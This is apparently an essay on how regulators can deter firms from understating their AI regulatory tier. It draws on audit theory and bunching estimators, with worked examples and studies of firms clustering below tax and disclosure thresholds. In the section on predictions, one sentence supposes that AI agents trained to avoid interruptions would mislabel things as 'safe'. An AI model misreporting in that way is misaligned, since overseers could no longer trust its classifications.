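### Why an overseer should check low claims

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an investor and a firm whose project has an uncertain return. Only the firm sees the return, unless someone pays to verify it. The unverified payment can't vary with what the firm reports, because the firm would always report whatever made the payment smallest. The best fixed rule looks like a bond, in which the firm pays a set amount without any check, and verification happens only when the firm says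 its return is too low to pay.

In a tier scheme, accepting the high tier is like paying in full. The overseer has little reason to check whether firms that accept it belong there, since few would volunteer for unnecessary duties. The overseer should instead verify claims to a lower tier, which would reduce a firm's duties.

Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde applied similar reasoning to tax audits in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985). They found that a cut-off rule, under which the agency audits everyone who reports an income below a certain level and nobody above it, does at least as well as audits that ignore what taxpayers report. If taxes and fines are fixed sums, the cut-off rule is also the cheapest way to make people report truthfully.

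With only two tiers, a strict cut-off rule requires the overseer to check every low-tier claim. That would defeat the purpose of tiers, because most systems do belong in the lower one. Townsend offers an alternative by showing that random verification can do better than a fixed rule. His result is compatible with the finding on cut-offs, which rules out audits that ignore the report. An overseer can use the report to decide which claims are eligible for checks, and then choose among them at random.

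Kim Border and Joel Sobel found that under the best audit scheme, the chance of an audit falls as reported income rises, liars pay fines, and taxpayers who prove honest receive a rebate. Border did not expect rebates to become law, partly because only the honest taxpayers who happened to be audited would get one.

Kaplow and Shavell studied schemes in which people report their own harmful acts. Someone who reports always pays an amount r, while someone who stays silent faces a larger sanction s with probability p. People therefore report if r is no more than ps. When r equals ps, the scheme deters as much harm as one without self-reporting, but the authority no longer has to examine the people who confess.

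With several kinds of act, they find that the authority should examine people who report no harm most often and people who report the worst harm not at all. If a report i costs the reporter rᵢ and the heaviest report costs r̄, the required chance of examination is

pᵢ = (r̄ − rᵢ) / (s − rᵢ)

Suppose the low tier costs a firm nothing, the middle tier costs €10,000 and the high tier costs €40,000, and a firm caught lying can pay at most €500,000 in total. The overseer then needs to check 8% of low claims, about 6% of middle claims and no high claims. Adding a middle tier doesn't remove the need for checks, because a firm that belongs in the high tier can also understate by claiming the middle one.

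An overseer can also use the formula when lowering the cost of honest reporting. If templates and shared tools cut the cost of the high tier to €20,000, the overseer needs to check only 4% of low claims. Lowering this cost has limits that do not arise in the original model, where r is a payment and changing it only moves money. High-tier duties also protect job applicants, so if the overseer removes too many duties, honest classification will do little to protect them.

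Self-reporting has to be rewarded when it happens before detection. Under Article 80 of the AI Act, a provider that corrects an honest mistake avoids a penalty even if an authority has already found the mistake, so the provider has no reason to come forward earlier. A lower penalty for voluntary correction would give providers a reason to report before they are caught.

Inspection errors complicate the scheme. If inspectors miss half of the false claims they examine, they need to examine twice as many to deter the same firms. Inspectors may also penalise honest firms by mistake. Kaplow and Shavell observe that if their scheme works perfectly apart from such mistakes, everyone it punishes for false reporting is innocent, because all the guilty have already confessed. Wrongful penalties are a bigger problem for a test like "materially influencing" than for a measured quantity, because inspectors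 and honest providers can easily disagree about what the phrase means.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies many parties who report to an overseer that has announced how often it will audit each kind of report. A party misreports if its best available lie would leave it better off than honesty, and otherwise tells the truth. In a tier scheme, honesty is most burdensome for the parties with the heaviest duties, so the model predicts that the riskiest systems will be understated first. But the model's penalty depends on what a party claims, not on how far the claim is from the truth. In practice, a blatant lie about a dangerous system may be easier to prove than a strained reading of a borderline one.

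Das and colleagues also assume that a party with nothing to gain either way does whatever is worst for the overseer, so checking exactly 8% of low claims would not be enough. Checking slightly more would be. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues that the right amount of checking is the least that removes the gain from misreporting.

### Checks that the overseer expects to find nothing

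Most of these results assume that the overseer announces its checks in advance and then carries them out. In the earlier example of 1,000 hiring tools, once providers have removed the ranking from 20 of them, 80 tools still rank applicants and belong in the high tier, and the other 920 belong in the lower one. If understating saves €40,000 and the penalty is €500,000, the authority needs to check about 74 of the 920 low claims to deter understating. If the threat works, all 74 checks will find an honest provider.

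After a year of such results, the authority will find it hard to justify the cost of the checks. A manager could send the inspectors to a sector with known violations, and nothing would go wrong at first. But providers who expected this would never have believed the threat of inspection, so the checks deter only if the authority continues them even when they seem pointless.

Graetz and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that the tax agency can commit to an audit policy in advance. In their game, the agency audits only when it expects an audit to be worth its cost, given the returns it has received. The agency never audits people who report a high income and audits some of those who report a low one, according to Caltech.

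The same reasoning applies to the hiring tools. Suppose a check costs the authority €5,000, and exposing a false claim prevents harm that it values at €200,000. Checking is worthwhile only if at least one low claim in 40 is false. If fewer are false, the authority stops checking and lying becomes safe, but if more are false, it checks every claim and lying becomes too risky. In equilibrium, about 24 of the 944 low claims are false, so 30% of the 80 providers understate. The authority checks 8% of low claims, just enough to leave providers indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

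Caltech reports Louis Wilde's observation that a larger share of strategic taxpayers changes neither the number of audits nor the number of liars. In the example, about 24 of the 80 providers understate, whether 30 or all 80 are willing to lie. If only ten are willing, all ten lie and the authority never checks. Unless the authority values the fine itself, a larger fine doesn't reduce the number of false claims either. It only lets the authority check less often, which is a much less encouraging result than Becker's.

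The taxation game also predicts that higher tax rates will improve compliance, because fines rise with the tax evaded and the agency has more money to recover. This result doesn't carry over to AI oversight. An AI authority doesn't collect the compliance costs a firm avoids, so more expensive duties would not give it the same reason to inspect.

A tax agency can commit itself to some checks. Automatic matching of wage records is close to a commitment, since every worker knows it will happen. The agency also carried out about 50,000 random audits every two or three years and used the results to decide which other returns to examine, so even audits that found nothing provided useful data. An AI authority could defend random checks of exemptions in the same way, because they would show how many exemptions are wrong.

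Secrecy is a poor substitute for commitment in these models. According to *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, hiding the audit policy can help only for reasons outside its model, such as a dislike of unknown odds. Das and colleagues find that an overseer who adjusts its checks to the reports it receives does no better than one with fixed audit rates, if there are many parties and none can shift the overall pattern alone.

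### What the theory predicts

If understatement is strategic, it should be most common where S is large, such as among small firms with no quality management system that are selling their first high-risk product. Where a number sets the tier, cases should cluster just below the threshold, and the clustering should be stronger where the jump in duties is bigger. Honest mistakes can go either way, so strategic understatement should make wrong classifications lean towards the lower tier. Wrong classifications should also be rarer where outsiders hold records that can contradict a false claim. Similarly, training that penalises interruptions should lead AI agents to produce more "safe" labels.

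Two other predictions conflict. The threshold result from Das and colleagues implies that understatement starts with the riskiest systems. If vague criteria matter more, false claims should concentrate near the boundary between tiers, where a provider can most easily defend them. An authority could test which prediction holds by examining a random sample of low-tier claims and recording how far each false one was from the boundary.

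The theory doesn't give a rate of understating. The 30% figure assumes that exposing a false claim is worth €200,000 to the authority, which is an invented value. At €100,000, about 48 of the 80 providers, or 60%, would understate. Nobody has measured this value for an AI authority, and the chance of detection under the high-risk rules is unknown because the duties have not started. When the European Commission estimated the savings from ending registration, it assumed that at most 20% of potentially high-risk systems could qualify for an exemption. It gave no evidence for that number, which covers legitimate exemptions and not false ones.

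## How bunching estimators measure clustering below a threshold

Where a numerical threshold sets the tier, the theory predicts that firms will cluster just below it. Tax economists developed bunching estimation to measure such clusters. A researcher compares the observed distribution of the running variable with a counterfactual, an estimate of the distribution without the threshold. The researcher then uses the surplus of firms just below the threshold and the shortfall just above it to estimate how many have moved down. This requires records of size but no inspections, which makes the method attractive for AI rules that no authority has yet audited.

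According to the World Bank's introductory guide *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, economists at first saw bunching as a nuisance. Regression discontinuity, a common way of measuring a rule's effects, compares cases just above and below a threshold and assumes that nobody has crossed it to escape the rule. Bunching estimation drops that assumption and measures the crossing.

### A worked example

Suppose a rule puts AI providers with a turnover of €10 million or more in a higher tier, and a researcher has turnover figures for several thousand providers. The researcher sorts them into bins €100,000 wide and counts the firms in each. The researcher then excludes the bins around the threshold, here from €9.7 million to €10.4 million, and fits a smooth curve to the rest, usually a polynomial because it is flexible enough to follow gentle bends. The curve predicts 100 firms per bin in the excluded range.

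| Turnover (€ million) | Predicted firms | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7–9.8 | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| 9.8–9.9 | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| 9.9–10.0 | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| 10.0–10.1 | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| 10.1–10.2 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 10.2–10.3 | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| 10.3–10.4 | 100 | 70 | −30 |

The excess mass, B, is the surplus of 30 + 50 + 80 = 160 firms below the threshold. The missing mass is the shortfall above it, which is also 160 firms. The two should match if every extra firm below the threshold came from just above it. They can differ if some firms leave the data or if the curve has the wrong shape.

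To compare thresholds in crowded and sparse parts of a distribution, researchers divide the excess mass by h₀, the predicted number of firms per bin at the threshold:

b = B / h₀ = 160 / 100 = 1.6 bins

This normalised bunching equals €160,000 of turnover. The surplus would be 160 firms if every firm within €160,000 above the threshold, and no other, had moved below it. The firm at the top of that range is the marginal buncher, which does equally well by moving or staying.

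In the example, however, the missing firms are spread over four bins. The curve predicts 400 firms in those bins, and 160 of them, or 40%, have moved. The share of the whole higher tier that escapes its duties is smaller. If 3,200 firms would have been in that tier without any avoidance, the 160 that moved are 5% of it.

The estimate depends on which bins the researcher leaves out when fitting the curve. *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Regulatory Thresholds* (St.Clair 2016) studied New York charities, which at the time needed an outside accountant's review once their revenue passed $100,000. St.Clair used $1,000 bins and left out the range from $90,000 to $120,000, which he chose by eye. If the omitted range is too narrow, some bunchers remain in the data used to fit the curve, and the estimate is too low. If it is too wide, the curve must be estimated across a longer gap from less data.

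St. Clair also drew 500 random resamples of the data and repeated the estimate on each to see how much it varied by chance. Researchers usually report results for several omitted ranges and polynomial degrees as well.

### Kinks and notches

In *Bunching*, Kleven (2016) distinguishes two kinds of threshold. At a kink, the slope of the incentive changes, as when a higher tax rate applies only to income above a certain amount. At a notch, the level of the incentive jumps. Numerical AI tiers create notches, but bunching estimation and the main dispute about it both began with kinks.

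Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, used bunching to estimate how strongly reported income responds to tax. Suppose the tax rate on each extra euro rises from t₀ to t₁ at an income of K. Some people who would have earned a little more than K at the lower rate now stop at K. In the standard model, they come from a range above K whose width is

Δz = K × [((1 − t₀) / (1 − t₁))^e − 1]

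Here e is the elasticity, the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra euro. If the marginal tax rate goes from 10% to 20% at €50,000 and e is 0.3, people who would have earned between €50,000 and about €51,800 stop at €50,000. A researcher works backwards from the excess mass, B, to estimate e. For a small kink, B is roughly h₀ × Δz, so the researcher divides B by h₀ to get the width, Δz, and uses that to calculate e.

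A notch produces both a cluster and a hole above it, while a kink produces only a cluster, because people further up also reduce their income a little and fill the space. Kleven and Waseem developed a method for notches using Pakistani tax records in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), later published as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*. In Pakistan, crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's entire income. At the 500,000-rupee notch, the rate rose from 10% to 12.5%. Someone earning exactly 500,000 rupees kept 450,000, while someone earning one rupee more kept about 437,500 and had to earn more than 514,000 to make up the loss.

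Economists call the range between 500,000 and 514,000 rupees a dominated region, since anyone in it could have more money for less work. Its width depends only on the tax schedule. With an old rate t and an increase Δt at the threshold z*, it is

Δt × z* / (1 − t − Δt)

Bunchers also come from beyond the dominated region, because people a little further up gain leisure by moving down, at a small cost in money. The marginal buncher is indifferent between stopping at the threshold and earning the best available income above it. If r is the share by which the marginal buncher's original income exceeded the threshold, this condition is

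1/(1 + r) − [e/(1 + e)] × [1/(1 + r)]^(1 + 1/e) − [1/(1 + e)] × [1 − Δt/(1 − t)]^(1 + e) = 0

The first two terms are the value of stopping at the threshold, which is the income kept minus the effort of earning it. The last term is the value of staying above. A researcher estimates r from the data and solves for e by computer. If the marginal buncher at the 500,000-rupee notch gave up 40,000 rupees, r is 8% and e is only about 0.07. Notches can therefore produce large clusters even among people who respond weakly to ordinary tax changes.

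For a regulatory notch, a researcher can reverse the calculation to infer the cost of the rule. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) did this in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* for disclosure and governance rules on American listed companies above certain sizes. The marginal firm's loss from staying small must equal the cost of the rule minus any benefit the firm gets from complying. In the worked example, a firm that gives up €160,000 of turnover at a 10% profit margin loses €16,000 a year, so the higher tier must cost it about that much. This estimates S, the saving from a lower tier, from what firms do rather than how they answer surveys.

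The inference holds only for firms that actually reduce their sales. A provider that leaves €160,000 out of its reported turnover loses no sales and risks only a penalty, so its behaviour shows only how S compares with that risk.

### Firms that do not move, or miss the target

Without frictions, a notch would produce an exact spike at the threshold and an empty space above it. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that real data show neither. One reason is that many people don't respond at all. Kleven and Waseem found that about 90% of wage earners and 50–80% of the self-employed in dominated regions did not react to the notch. Experienced taxpayers were less likely to make this mistake, which suggests that ignorance of the rules was partly to blame.

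The dominated region therefore helps to measure friction. If a share a of those who should have left the region remain there, the excess mass without friction would be about B / (1 − a). For Pakistani wage earners, that is ten times the observed bunching. In the worked example, the bin just above the threshold holds 40 firms instead of 100. If those 40 are unaware of the rule or unable to adjust, the surplus without friction would be about 267 firms and normalised bunching about 2.7 bins.

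Some firms respond to a threshold but can't control the running variable precisely. A company's sales may come in higher or lower than planned, and its market value changes with its share price. Saez (1999), an earlier version of the tax study, explained that imperfect control produces a hump around the threshold instead of a spike. A researcher who measures only a narrow range misses part of the hump, while a wide range includes bins that firms have left.

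Adrien Alvero and Kairong Xiao developed a "fuzzy" estimator for this problem, which Alvero (2022), in *Three Essays in Financial Economics*, sets out in detail. It uses the running total of firms up to each size instead of the number in each bin. In the worked example, the observed total exceeds the predicted one by 30 after the lowest omitted bin, then by 80, 160, 100, 60, 30 and finally 0. The sum of these differences, 460, is the area A of a bulge between the two running totals. The estimated range from which firms moved is

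Δq = √(2A / h₀) = √(920 / 100) ≈ 3.0 bins

If every firm in the range moved exactly to the threshold, the bulge would be a triangle with base Δq and height h₀ × Δq, which gives the formula. Random fluctuations lower and widen the triangle but leave its area roughly the same.

The three calculations give ranges of about €160,000, €270,000 and €300,000 from the same seven counts because they make different assumptions about the firms still above the threshold. The friction adjustment assumes these firms never tried to move, while the fuzzy estimator assumes some of them aimed for the threshold and missed. The counts alone can't show which assumption is right.

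In simulated data, where Alvero knew the true answer, the fuzzy estimator recovered it even with substantial noise, while the standard method's estimates were too low. Alvero then applied both methods to American banks near a $10 billion regulatory threshold, using only about 400 observations between $9 billion and $11 billion. The fuzzy estimate was 10% of assets, compared with 1–3% from the standard method. The larger figure agreed with a more elaborate model of the same banks, but Alvero and Xiao had helped build that model, so this agreement supports the fuzzy estimator less strongly than the simulations do.

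### Tests for a break, and round numbers

A researcher who only wants to know whether the distribution jumps at the threshold can use a density test. Justin McCrary's widely used 2008 test fits a separate curve to the bins on each side and checks whether the two curves meet at the threshold. A later test by Matias Cattaneo, Michael Jansson and Xinwei Ma uses the running total of observations, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a bin width.

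In the worked example, the two bins next to the threshold hold 220 firms between them. If the threshold made no difference, about 110 would fall on each side, and chance would typically shift that number by seven or eight. The observed split of 180 to 40 is far outside that range. With only six firms, chance alone would put five or more on the lower side about one time in nine. A density test can therefore establish a break only with enough cases near the threshold, and it doesn't measure how many firms moved or how far.

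Firms and people also cluster at round numbers that have no legal meaning. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, found wages bunched at round amounts even in administrative records, where rounding by survey respondents can't explain it. Lawmakers often choose round thresholds, so some of the surplus near a threshold may have nothing to do with the rule.

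Researchers usually correct for round-number reporting by measuring bunching at similar round numbers where no rule applies and subtracting the average. If turnover figures in the example also show normalised bunching of 0.4 bins near €9 million and €11 million, the rule accounts for 1.2 of the 1.6 bins at €10 million. Rounding can also hide bunching when the round number falls in the higher tier. If a rule starts at exactly 50 employees, for example, firms that round to 50 can mask those that moved down to 49.

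Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, showed that the standard estimate can also be biased when the same firm stays near a threshold for several years or disappears from the data after crossing it. The standard estimate exaggerated bunching among charities. Marx's method instead takes firms of similar size and looks for a surplus of them at the year-to-year growth rates that would bring them just under the threshold. When St.Clair used this method for the New York charities, the estimates of bunching fell by about 40% on average.

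Following the same firms over time can also show whether they only delay income. A charity that delays a December donation until January to stay below the threshold should grow unusually fast the next year. St.Clair found no such jump, but delaying income every year would partly hide one.

### The part of the curve that nobody observes

Every estimate so far depends on the counterfactual near the threshold, where the rule has distorted the data. Sören Blomquist and co-authors argue that this is a fundamental problem for kinks, in a critique whose early version was titled *The Bunching Estimator Cannot Identify the Taxable Income Elasticity*. At a kink, a researcher observes one number, the size of the cluster, but needs to know both how far people moved and how many would have been in each part of the range they left.

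A cluster of a given size can come from a narrow or a wide range above the threshold, depending on how many firms would have been there without the threshold. Suppose a cluster contains 160 extra firms. If there would have been 100 firms per bin just above the threshold, the extra firms came from 1.6 bins. If there would have been 200 per bin, they came from 0.8 bins, and if there would have been 50, from 3.2. Fitting a polynomial to firms further away doesn't show which case is right, because the choice of polynomial is itself an assumption about how many firms would have been near the threshold.

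Song (2024), in *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, uses American tax records for married couples to show how much this choice can matter. The conventional estimate of the elasticity fell from 0.44 to 0.30 as the degree of the polynomial rose from 7 to 10, partly because the usual method assumes that the higher tax rate only scaled the number of people at each income above the kink. Song first converts those incomes to what people would have earned under the lower rate, then fits the curve. The resulting estimate, 0.41 in Song's illustration, is stable from degree 5 to 11.

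Song's correction still assumes that the counterfactual is analytic, a strong form of smoothness under which the shape of a curve on either side of a gap determines its shape inside the gap. Nobody can check this directly for firms or taxpayers. Where it seems doubtful, Song recommends setting upper and lower limits on the counterfactual and reporting a range of results. In the example with 160 extra firms, limits of 80 and 125 firms per bin would give a range of 1.3 to 2 bins. For the standard tax model, this approach reproduces the bounds that Blomquist and co-authors and Bertanha and co-authors derived earlier.

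Observed data can supply the counterfactual in place of a fitted curve. Ewens and colleagues used the distribution of company sizes in years when a threshold was not in force as the counterfactual for the years when it was. They also checked placebo thresholds, sizes at which no rule applied, and found no bunching there. St.Clair compared New York charities with those in other states, which had no cluster at $100,000, and got almost the same result as with the fitted curve. Both designs still assume that nothing else changed the distribution, but that is easier to defend than an assumption about the shape of a curve that can't be observed.

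Another reply is to use bunching without first estimating an elasticity. Moore does this to predict the effects of tax reforms, which avoids a key part of the problem but answers fewer policy questions. A researcher who wants to know how many providers avoid an oversight tier doesn't need an elasticity either. A notch leaves a hole as well as a cluster, so the researcher has two measurements. An error in the counterfactual curve would still make both wrong.

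### What bunching leaves open about AI tiers

Even a perfect count of the firms that moved below the threshold would include firms that changed their behavior as well as firms that understated their figures. The 160 firms in the worked example may have turned down customers, delayed invoices, or reported false figures. St.Clair could not tell whether charities had given up revenue or failed to report it.

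Researchers can sometimes use outside information to separate real responses from misreporting. Kleven and Waseem compared the income wage earners declared with the wages their employers had reported, since people rarely evade tax on income that someone else reports. Bunching in the employers' figures suggested that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. Saez found bunching at the first kink of an American tax credit only among the self-employed, who have more freedom over what they report, and showed that a simple model of evasion could explain it. This evidence is less direct, because greater freedom over working hours might produce a similar pattern.

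The design of a threshold can also help separate false reporting from real changes in production. In *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, Waseem studied a rule under which Pakistani companies paid the higher of two taxes, 35% of profit or 0.5% of turnover. The turnover tax applied when reported profit fell below 1.43% of turnover. Above that line, each rupee of invented costs saved a company 0.35 rupees of tax, while below it invented costs saved nothing because the tax no longer depended on profit. Real production decisions hardly changed at the line, since a company kept 99.5% of each extra rupee of sales on one side and all of it on the other.

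In Waseem's model, the real response moves a company's profit rate by only 0.007 percentage points for each unit of elasticity, far less than the bin width of about 0.2 points. The large cluster in the data therefore had to come mostly from false reporting. For an AI tier, a researcher would need a similar threshold, where a firm gains little by changing its product but a lot by changing its report. Without one, bunching gives at most an upper limit on misreporting by firms near the threshold.

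The estimate does not even give an upper limit for the tier as a whole, because some firms move too far below the threshold to appear in the cluster. A provider with a turnover of €12 million could split into two companies of €6 million each. Neither company would add to the surplus just below €10 million, and one missing firm at €12 million would be impossible to notice. Ewens and colleagues point out that listed companies may deliberately go well below a threshold so that a rise in their share price doesn't push them over it. False reports may be especially easy to miss, because a firm that cuts its real turnover loses more sales with each further cut, while a firm that invents its figures can report a number well below the threshold almost as easily as one just below it.

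Tiers that depend on a judgement, such as the one set by the Article 6(3) exemption, have no running variable. Training compute is a running variable, but few developers build models near the legal thresholds, so the estimate would depend on a handful of cases.

### Substitutes when the tier is a judgement

A scored questionnaire such as Canada's impact assessment comes closest to a running variable. But its scores cluster at some totals even when everyone answers honestly, because each answer is worth a fixed number of points and some totals are easier to reach than others. A researcher could list the possible combinations of answers to see where natural peaks occur, or compare clustering near the cut-offs with clustering near scores that have no consequences.

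The World Bank guide cites research on teachers who raised pupils' test scores above the pass mark, so bunching methods can work even when the person assigning the score has some discretion. Individual answers to Canada's questionnaire would help explain why projects fall just below a cut-off. If these projects differ from those just above it mainly on questions that nobody can check, departments have probably slanted their answers to lower their scores. If they differ on facts such as the type of decision being automated, the projects may carry less risk.

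A category can also depend on a number. Pakistan taxed people as self-employed if more than half their income came from self-employment, and as wage earners otherwise. The self-employed paid higher rates, and Kleven and Waseem found more people than expected just under the 50% share. An AI authority could ask employers how often recruiters depart from a hiring tool's ranking, and study that figure alongside the provider's claim that the tool does not influence decisions. If the authority set a formal cut-off for the figure, however, employers would have a reason to adjust it.

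With a yes-or-no judgement, the remaining option is to track the share of systems in each category before and after the rule starts. Suppose old product pages show that 10% of hiring tools sold in the EU ranked applicants before the high-risk duties began. Afterwards, providers declare 5% to be high-risk, but hands-on tests of a random sample find that 8% still rank applicants. In countries without such a rule, the share of ranking tools falls from 10% to 9% over the same period.

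Of the five-point gap, one point reflects a general trend away from ranking, one is a real response to the rule, and three are understatement. Without the tests, the researcher could not separate the real response from the understatement. Using product pages for the second measurement would take less work but be riskier, since providers can rewrite a page without changing the software. The foreign comparison fails if providers sell the same product everywhere and remove the ranking in all countries at once.

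Timing affects both this comparison and bunching. Saez found much clearer bunching in 1994 than in 1988, the first year a large American tax reform applied in full. People needed time to learn the new tax schedule and adjust to it. AI providers may learn faster, since many will have lawyers and several years' notice, but a comparison in the first months of a rule could still miss much of the response. Providers may also change their products before the rule takes effect, so the baseline should use data from before lawmakers announced it.

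## How strongly firms cluster below regulatory thresholds

Economists have measured how many more firms than expected sit just below certain thresholds, most of them in tax, accounting or employment law. The excess ranges from zero to 29% of the expected number. These estimates show how many firms act to avoid stricter rules, honestly or dishonestly, and under what conditions.

### Many thresholds in one country

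Researchers who study a single threshold may choose one where they can already see a cluster. Miglino and Roma reduced this problem in *The Costs of Firm Growth* by examining nearly all the main Italian thresholds based on revenue, assets or staff in 2022. They had revenue and staff figures for 4.55 million firms, and balance sheets for about 803,000 limited companies.

Firms clustered most strongly just below €65,000 of revenue, the limit for a flat tax on the self-employed. There were 29% more firms there than expected. Clusters below the limits for simplified bookkeeping were far smaller, at 2–4%. Firms did not cluster below 50 employees, the size at which they must reserve 7% of their jobs for disabled workers and file a report on gender equality.

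Under one Italian rule, a limited company must pay for a board of statutory auditors, who check its finances and legal compliance, if it exceeds €4 million in assets, €4 million in revenue or 20 employees for two years in a row. The surplus of firms just below the limit was 8.6% for assets, 1.3% for revenue and 13% for employees.

The 13% cluster at 20 employees is weaker evidence than it looks. Miglino and Roma ran placebo tests at sizes where no rule applies, such as every €5,000 of revenue. The flat-tax cluster was larger than 99.9% of the placebo clusters and the asset cluster larger than 99.8%, but the 20-employee cluster was larger than only 75%. Ranking the three clusters by the earlier percentages, such as the 13%, would therefore be wrong. This holds even though the test may be too strict for staff thresholds, because it includes every number up to 1,000 employees and the counts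 of very large firms are small and erratic.

Miglino and Roma estimated what each rule costs firms, starting with auditors' fees, which they put at about €17,000–22,000 per company based on an official fee scale. They calculated how strongly firms respond to a cost of that size, then applied the same responsiveness to the other thresholds. By this estimate, losing the flat tax costs a self-employed person €3,838, or about 10% of the value the business adds. The calculation assumes that a sole trader adjusts revenue no more easily than a company with sales of €4 million. If sole traders can more easily turn down jobs or take cash, the true cost is lower.

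### Charities that avoid a longer form

For years, American charities with receipts above $100,000 had to file a longer annual return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS estimated that the long form took 260 hours and the short form 164. Marx (2012), in *Regulatory Hurdles and Growth of Charitable Organizations*, estimated that the average charity near the limit cut its reported income by $600–1,000 to keep the short form. Even at $13 an hour, close to the lowest wage in a survey of people who prepare these returns, the extra 96 hours would cost about $1,250, so the response was smaller than the IRS estimate would suggest.

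Only charities that had been below the limit the year before clustered just under it. Those that had already filed the long form didn't cut their income even slightly to avoid filing it again. Marx concludes that much of the burden comes only once, when a charity learns the form and sets up its records.

The shortfall of charities above the limit was also larger than the surplus below it, because some charities didn't file on time when they first had to use the long form. Parties in a tier scheme can likewise fail to file instead of understating their tier or accepting the higher one, and an overseer who looks only at the filings received will miss them.

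Charities also respond to thresholds that no law has set. Homonoff, Spreen and St. Clair (2020), in *Balance Sheet Insolvency and Contribution Revenue in Public Charities*, found a cluster of charities just above zero net assets, the point below which a charity owes more than it owns. Creditors can't force an American charity into bankruptcy, so falling below zero has little immediate legal effect, but donors can look up a charity's net assets on rating websites. About 0.2% of all charities adjusted their figures to appear solvent, roughly twice the response to the IRS form.

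The quarter of charities that relied most on donations clustered below the threshold about five times as strongly as the quarter that relied on them least. Charities that clustered received about 7% more in donations in each of the next three years. If buyers avoid AI products with a "high-risk" label, providers will have a reason to understate their tier even where the high-risk duties cost little to meet.

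### The dispute over public float

Several American rules for listed companies depend on public float, the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold. The best known, which follows from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, requires companies with a float of $75 million or more to have an outside auditor attest to their internal financial controls. Smaller companies have always been exempt.

Ewens and colleagues found significant clusters of companies below three float thresholds. In the published version of their study, they estimated that the rules cost companies near the thresholds 1.2–1.8% of their market value. For the median listed company, they estimated a combined cost of 4.3%, or 2.1% to 6.3% under other assumptions.

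Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, studied only the $75 million threshold and reached a much milder conclusion. Between 2003 and 2015, companies reported a float of $66–75 million 1,272 times, against an expected 1,121. Of the 151 extra reports, 146 came from 2003–2009 and only five from 2010–2015, too few to distinguish from zero. Dharmapala considers the clustering modest and doubts that the rules still impose a heavy burden.

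Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of years. Ewens and colleagues based their main estimate for this threshold on 2003–2007, when Dharmapala also found clustering. They chose those years partly because the threshold changed in 2008, when companies below it also became subject to lighter disclosure rules.

The two studies conflict over the later period. In a robustness check in their 2022 draft, Ewens and colleagues estimate that crossing the threshold in 2008–2018 cost a company $156,000 a year. They attribute about $44,000 of this to the disclosure rules. The remaining $112,000 is close to their estimate of $122,000 for the earlier years, which suggests the burden hardly fell.

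Their later period includes 2008 and 2009, which Dharmapala counts among the years of strong clustering, but two years out of eleven seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. Dharmapala also checked a separate dataset from the securities regulator for 2009–2020 and found little clustering, so a fault in the original data is unlikely to explain the result.

Several things could have weakened the incentive after 2009. Auditors and companies had gained experience with the rules. Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010, so companies no longer had to worry about losing it. From 2012, many newly listed companies could skip the auditor's attestation for five years even with a float above $75 million. But the lighter disclosure rules had made it more valuable to stay below the threshold, which should have produced more clustering.

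The choice of counterfactual explains little of the difference between the two studies' estimates. Ewens and colleagues compared each distribution with those from years when the threshold didn't apply, while Dharmapala fitted a smooth curve. Both also tried the other's approach and got similar results.

The choice of estimator matters much more. Dharmapala spreads the surplus over all companies just above the threshold and finds that it equals the number of companies within $1.2 million of the threshold. Ewens and colleagues use the fuzzy estimator and adjust for companies that don't respond. They estimate that the marginal company would otherwise have had a float of about $95 million, almost $20 million above the threshold.

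Both figures can be right, because one reflects how many companies move below the threshold and the other reflects how far the most willing companies move. Dharmapala's estimates imply about 91 reports for each $1 million of float near the threshold in 2003–2009, or nearly 1,800 between $75 million and $94.5 million. If the 146 extra reports came from that range, about 8% of the companies in it moved. This reconciliation is rough because the samples and years differ.

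The last difference is in how the estimates are converted to money. Ewens and colleagues found that companies near the thresholds replaced equity with debt but did not change their investment or insider ownership. They therefore inferred the cost of the rules from the harm that excess debt does to a company. Dharmapala objects that this requires strong assumptions about how companies manage their float.

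Companies must decide which large shareholders count as insiders, so they can stay below the threshold by relabelling some of them, which costs much less than taking on debt. Gao (2016), whom Dharmapala cites, found that companies facing higher compliance costs counted more shares as insider-held. If many companies avoided the rules this way, the method of Ewens and colleagues overstates what the rules cost.

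Dharmapala's count is more useful than either cost estimate for judging how often companies avoid a stricter tier. The 151 extra reports are about 1.5% of all reports in the main sample from companies with a float of $50–150 million. That sample excludes 1,508 reports from companies that had probably crossed the threshold before. Under the rules, such a company stays in the stricter regime until its float falls below $50 million, so it gains nothing by reducing its float to $74 million.

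### Firms that choose the stricter regime

British businesses must register for value-added tax (VAT) once their yearly turnover passes a threshold, which was £85,000 in 2019. *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, 2019) linked VAT and corporation tax records for almost a million companies from 2004 to 2014. It found a clear cluster of companies below the threshold, but on average, 43% of the companies below it had registered anyway.

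A company might register because its turnover was higher the year before, or forget to leave the system afterwards. These explanations can't account for most of the 43%. Almost half of the companies that were registered and below the threshold in 2004/05 were still registered three years later, and more than a third were after five years. Liu and colleagues also tested for inertia and found that it explains only part of the pattern.

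The main explanation is that some firms make money by registering for VAT. A registered firm charges VAT on its sales but reclaims the VAT on its purchases. Suppose a hairdresser takes £80,000 a year from customers who won't pay higher prices, and spends £20,000 plus £4,000 of VAT on supplies. If registered, the hairdresser would recover the £4,000 but owe £13,333 on the same takings, at a 20% rate. A designer with the same costs who sells only to registered businesses can add VAT to every invoice, because the clients reclaim it. The designer gains £4,000 by registering, less the cost of the paperwork.

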